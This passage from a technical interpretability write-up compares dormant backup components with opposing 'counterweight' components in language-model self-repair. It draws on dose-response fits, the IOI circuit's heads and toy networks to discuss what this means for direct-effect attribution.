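| 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | 0.7 |

Both responses are perfectly linear, with slopes of −0.75 and −0.7, so both components count as counterweights. But in the intact network, N opposes the answer while B contributes nothing. To tell them apart, we need each component's contribution at a dose of +1, which is the constant plus the slope. The perfectly dormant backup in Gong and colleagues' proof also has a linear response, since the effect of ablating it is 1 − q.

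In the published fits that use one constant per component, 33 of the 52 counterweights have a negative constant and a negative slope, so they already opposed the verdict in the intact model, though some only slightly. The other 19 either supported the verdict or contributed less than 0.005 logits in either direction.

One Mistral neuron in layer 24 has a constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so it contributes 0.002 in the intact model and 0.188 when the core's signal is reversed to −1. This is almost the same pattern as B. A direction in one of Mistral's attention heads supports the verdict by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core is at −1. Because it already supports the verdict in the intact model, it is neither dormant nor opposed to the verdict there.

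### The IOI heads on the dose scale

For IOI, Ahmad and colleagues took name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and used 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Ten of the heads they tested come late enough in the model to respond. Seven of these responded reliably and roughly linearly, all with negative slopes. The slope was −0.89 for head 10.7 and between −0.13 and −0.02 for the other six.

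These slopes don't show that all seven heads oppose the answer in the intact model. One of them, 10.0, is a name mover, which copies the right name. In the joint ablations of the IOI circuit, removing backup 10.2, 10.10 or 11.9 from the intact model slightly lowered the logit difference, so these heads were helping too. Only 10.7 and 11.2 clearly worked against the answer in those experiments. The dose study counts the seventh head, 11.6, as a backup, but Wang and colleagues don't list it as one.

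Head 11.10, the other negative name mover, had a curved response because it responds to 10.7 as well as to the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 along with the core, the response became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled. *Copy Suppression* had found the same link between the two heads. Once one has suppressed a word, the other has less to suppress, so each can compensate for the loss of the other.

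The classification of individual heads is somewhat fragile. After refitting without the clean measurement, two of the reachable heads no longer had reliable slopes, and a head too early for the core to influence gained one.

### What would distinguish the two accounts

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Gong and colleagues call a backup *dormant* if ablating it from the intact model has no effect. Ahmad and colleagues call a response *standing* if the later component is already sensitive to the core in the intact model. B satisfies both definitions, because its output is 0, so ablating it has no effect, but a small reduction in A would raise that output.

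To distinguish opposition from dormancy, a researcher can ablate the later component while leaving everything else intact. If the answer improves, the component was opposing it. If nothing changes and the component becomes important only after the earlier one is removed, it was dormant in Gong and colleagues' sense. Several inputs can cause the opposition, so the researcher also has to vary the earlier component to measure how much of the opposition depends on it.

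According to Ahmad and colleagues, a component that has almost no sensitivity to the core in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would refute the claim that compensation always comes from a standing response. For example, suppose we change B's formula on the clean input to 1.5 × max(0, 1 − A). B then stays at 0 as A falls from 2 to 1, and rises only as A falls further, reaching 1.5 when A is removed. Small reductions in A therefore have no effect on B. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results don't rule out components like this.

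Detecting a threshold would require closely spaced doses just below +1, but the study has only +½ in that range. The even growth that Gong and colleagues measured in the IOI backups is some evidence against a threshold. However, it is an average, and individual backups that switch on at different points could produce the same result.

The dose study is also too narrow to show how common standing opposition is. Apart from the small IOI test, it covers one true-or-false task, measured at a single answer position. Ahmad and colleagues deliberately chose components with a clear connection to words about truth, which would have excluded any backup without one. The ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays therefore applies only to that selection. The study is a preprint, and they have promised to release the code with the final version.

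### What this means for direct effects

Rushing and Nanda ask what a component's "true effect" is if it has a large direct effect but later components fully compensate when it is removed. The answer depends on what those later components were doing before the removal. In BACKUP, B was idle, so the intact network relies on A's direct effect of 2. In the erasure example, N was already cancelling most of P's output, so P's direct effect of 1 describes only what P writes, and the model would lose 0.3 without P.

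When some of the repair comes from released opposition, it would therefore be a mistake to add all of the measured repair back to the damage from an ablation. Doing so would credit the IOI name movers with influence on the answer that the negative heads normally cancel.

One alternative is to freeze only the later components that are dormant in the intact model and let those that oppose the answer respond. This gives 2 for A, with B frozen, and 0.3 for P, with N free to respond. It is unclear how to apply this rule to heads such as 10.2, which help a little in the intact model and more once the name movers are ablated. Freezing 10.2 leaves out its extra help, while letting it respond subtracts that help from the effect measured for the name movers.
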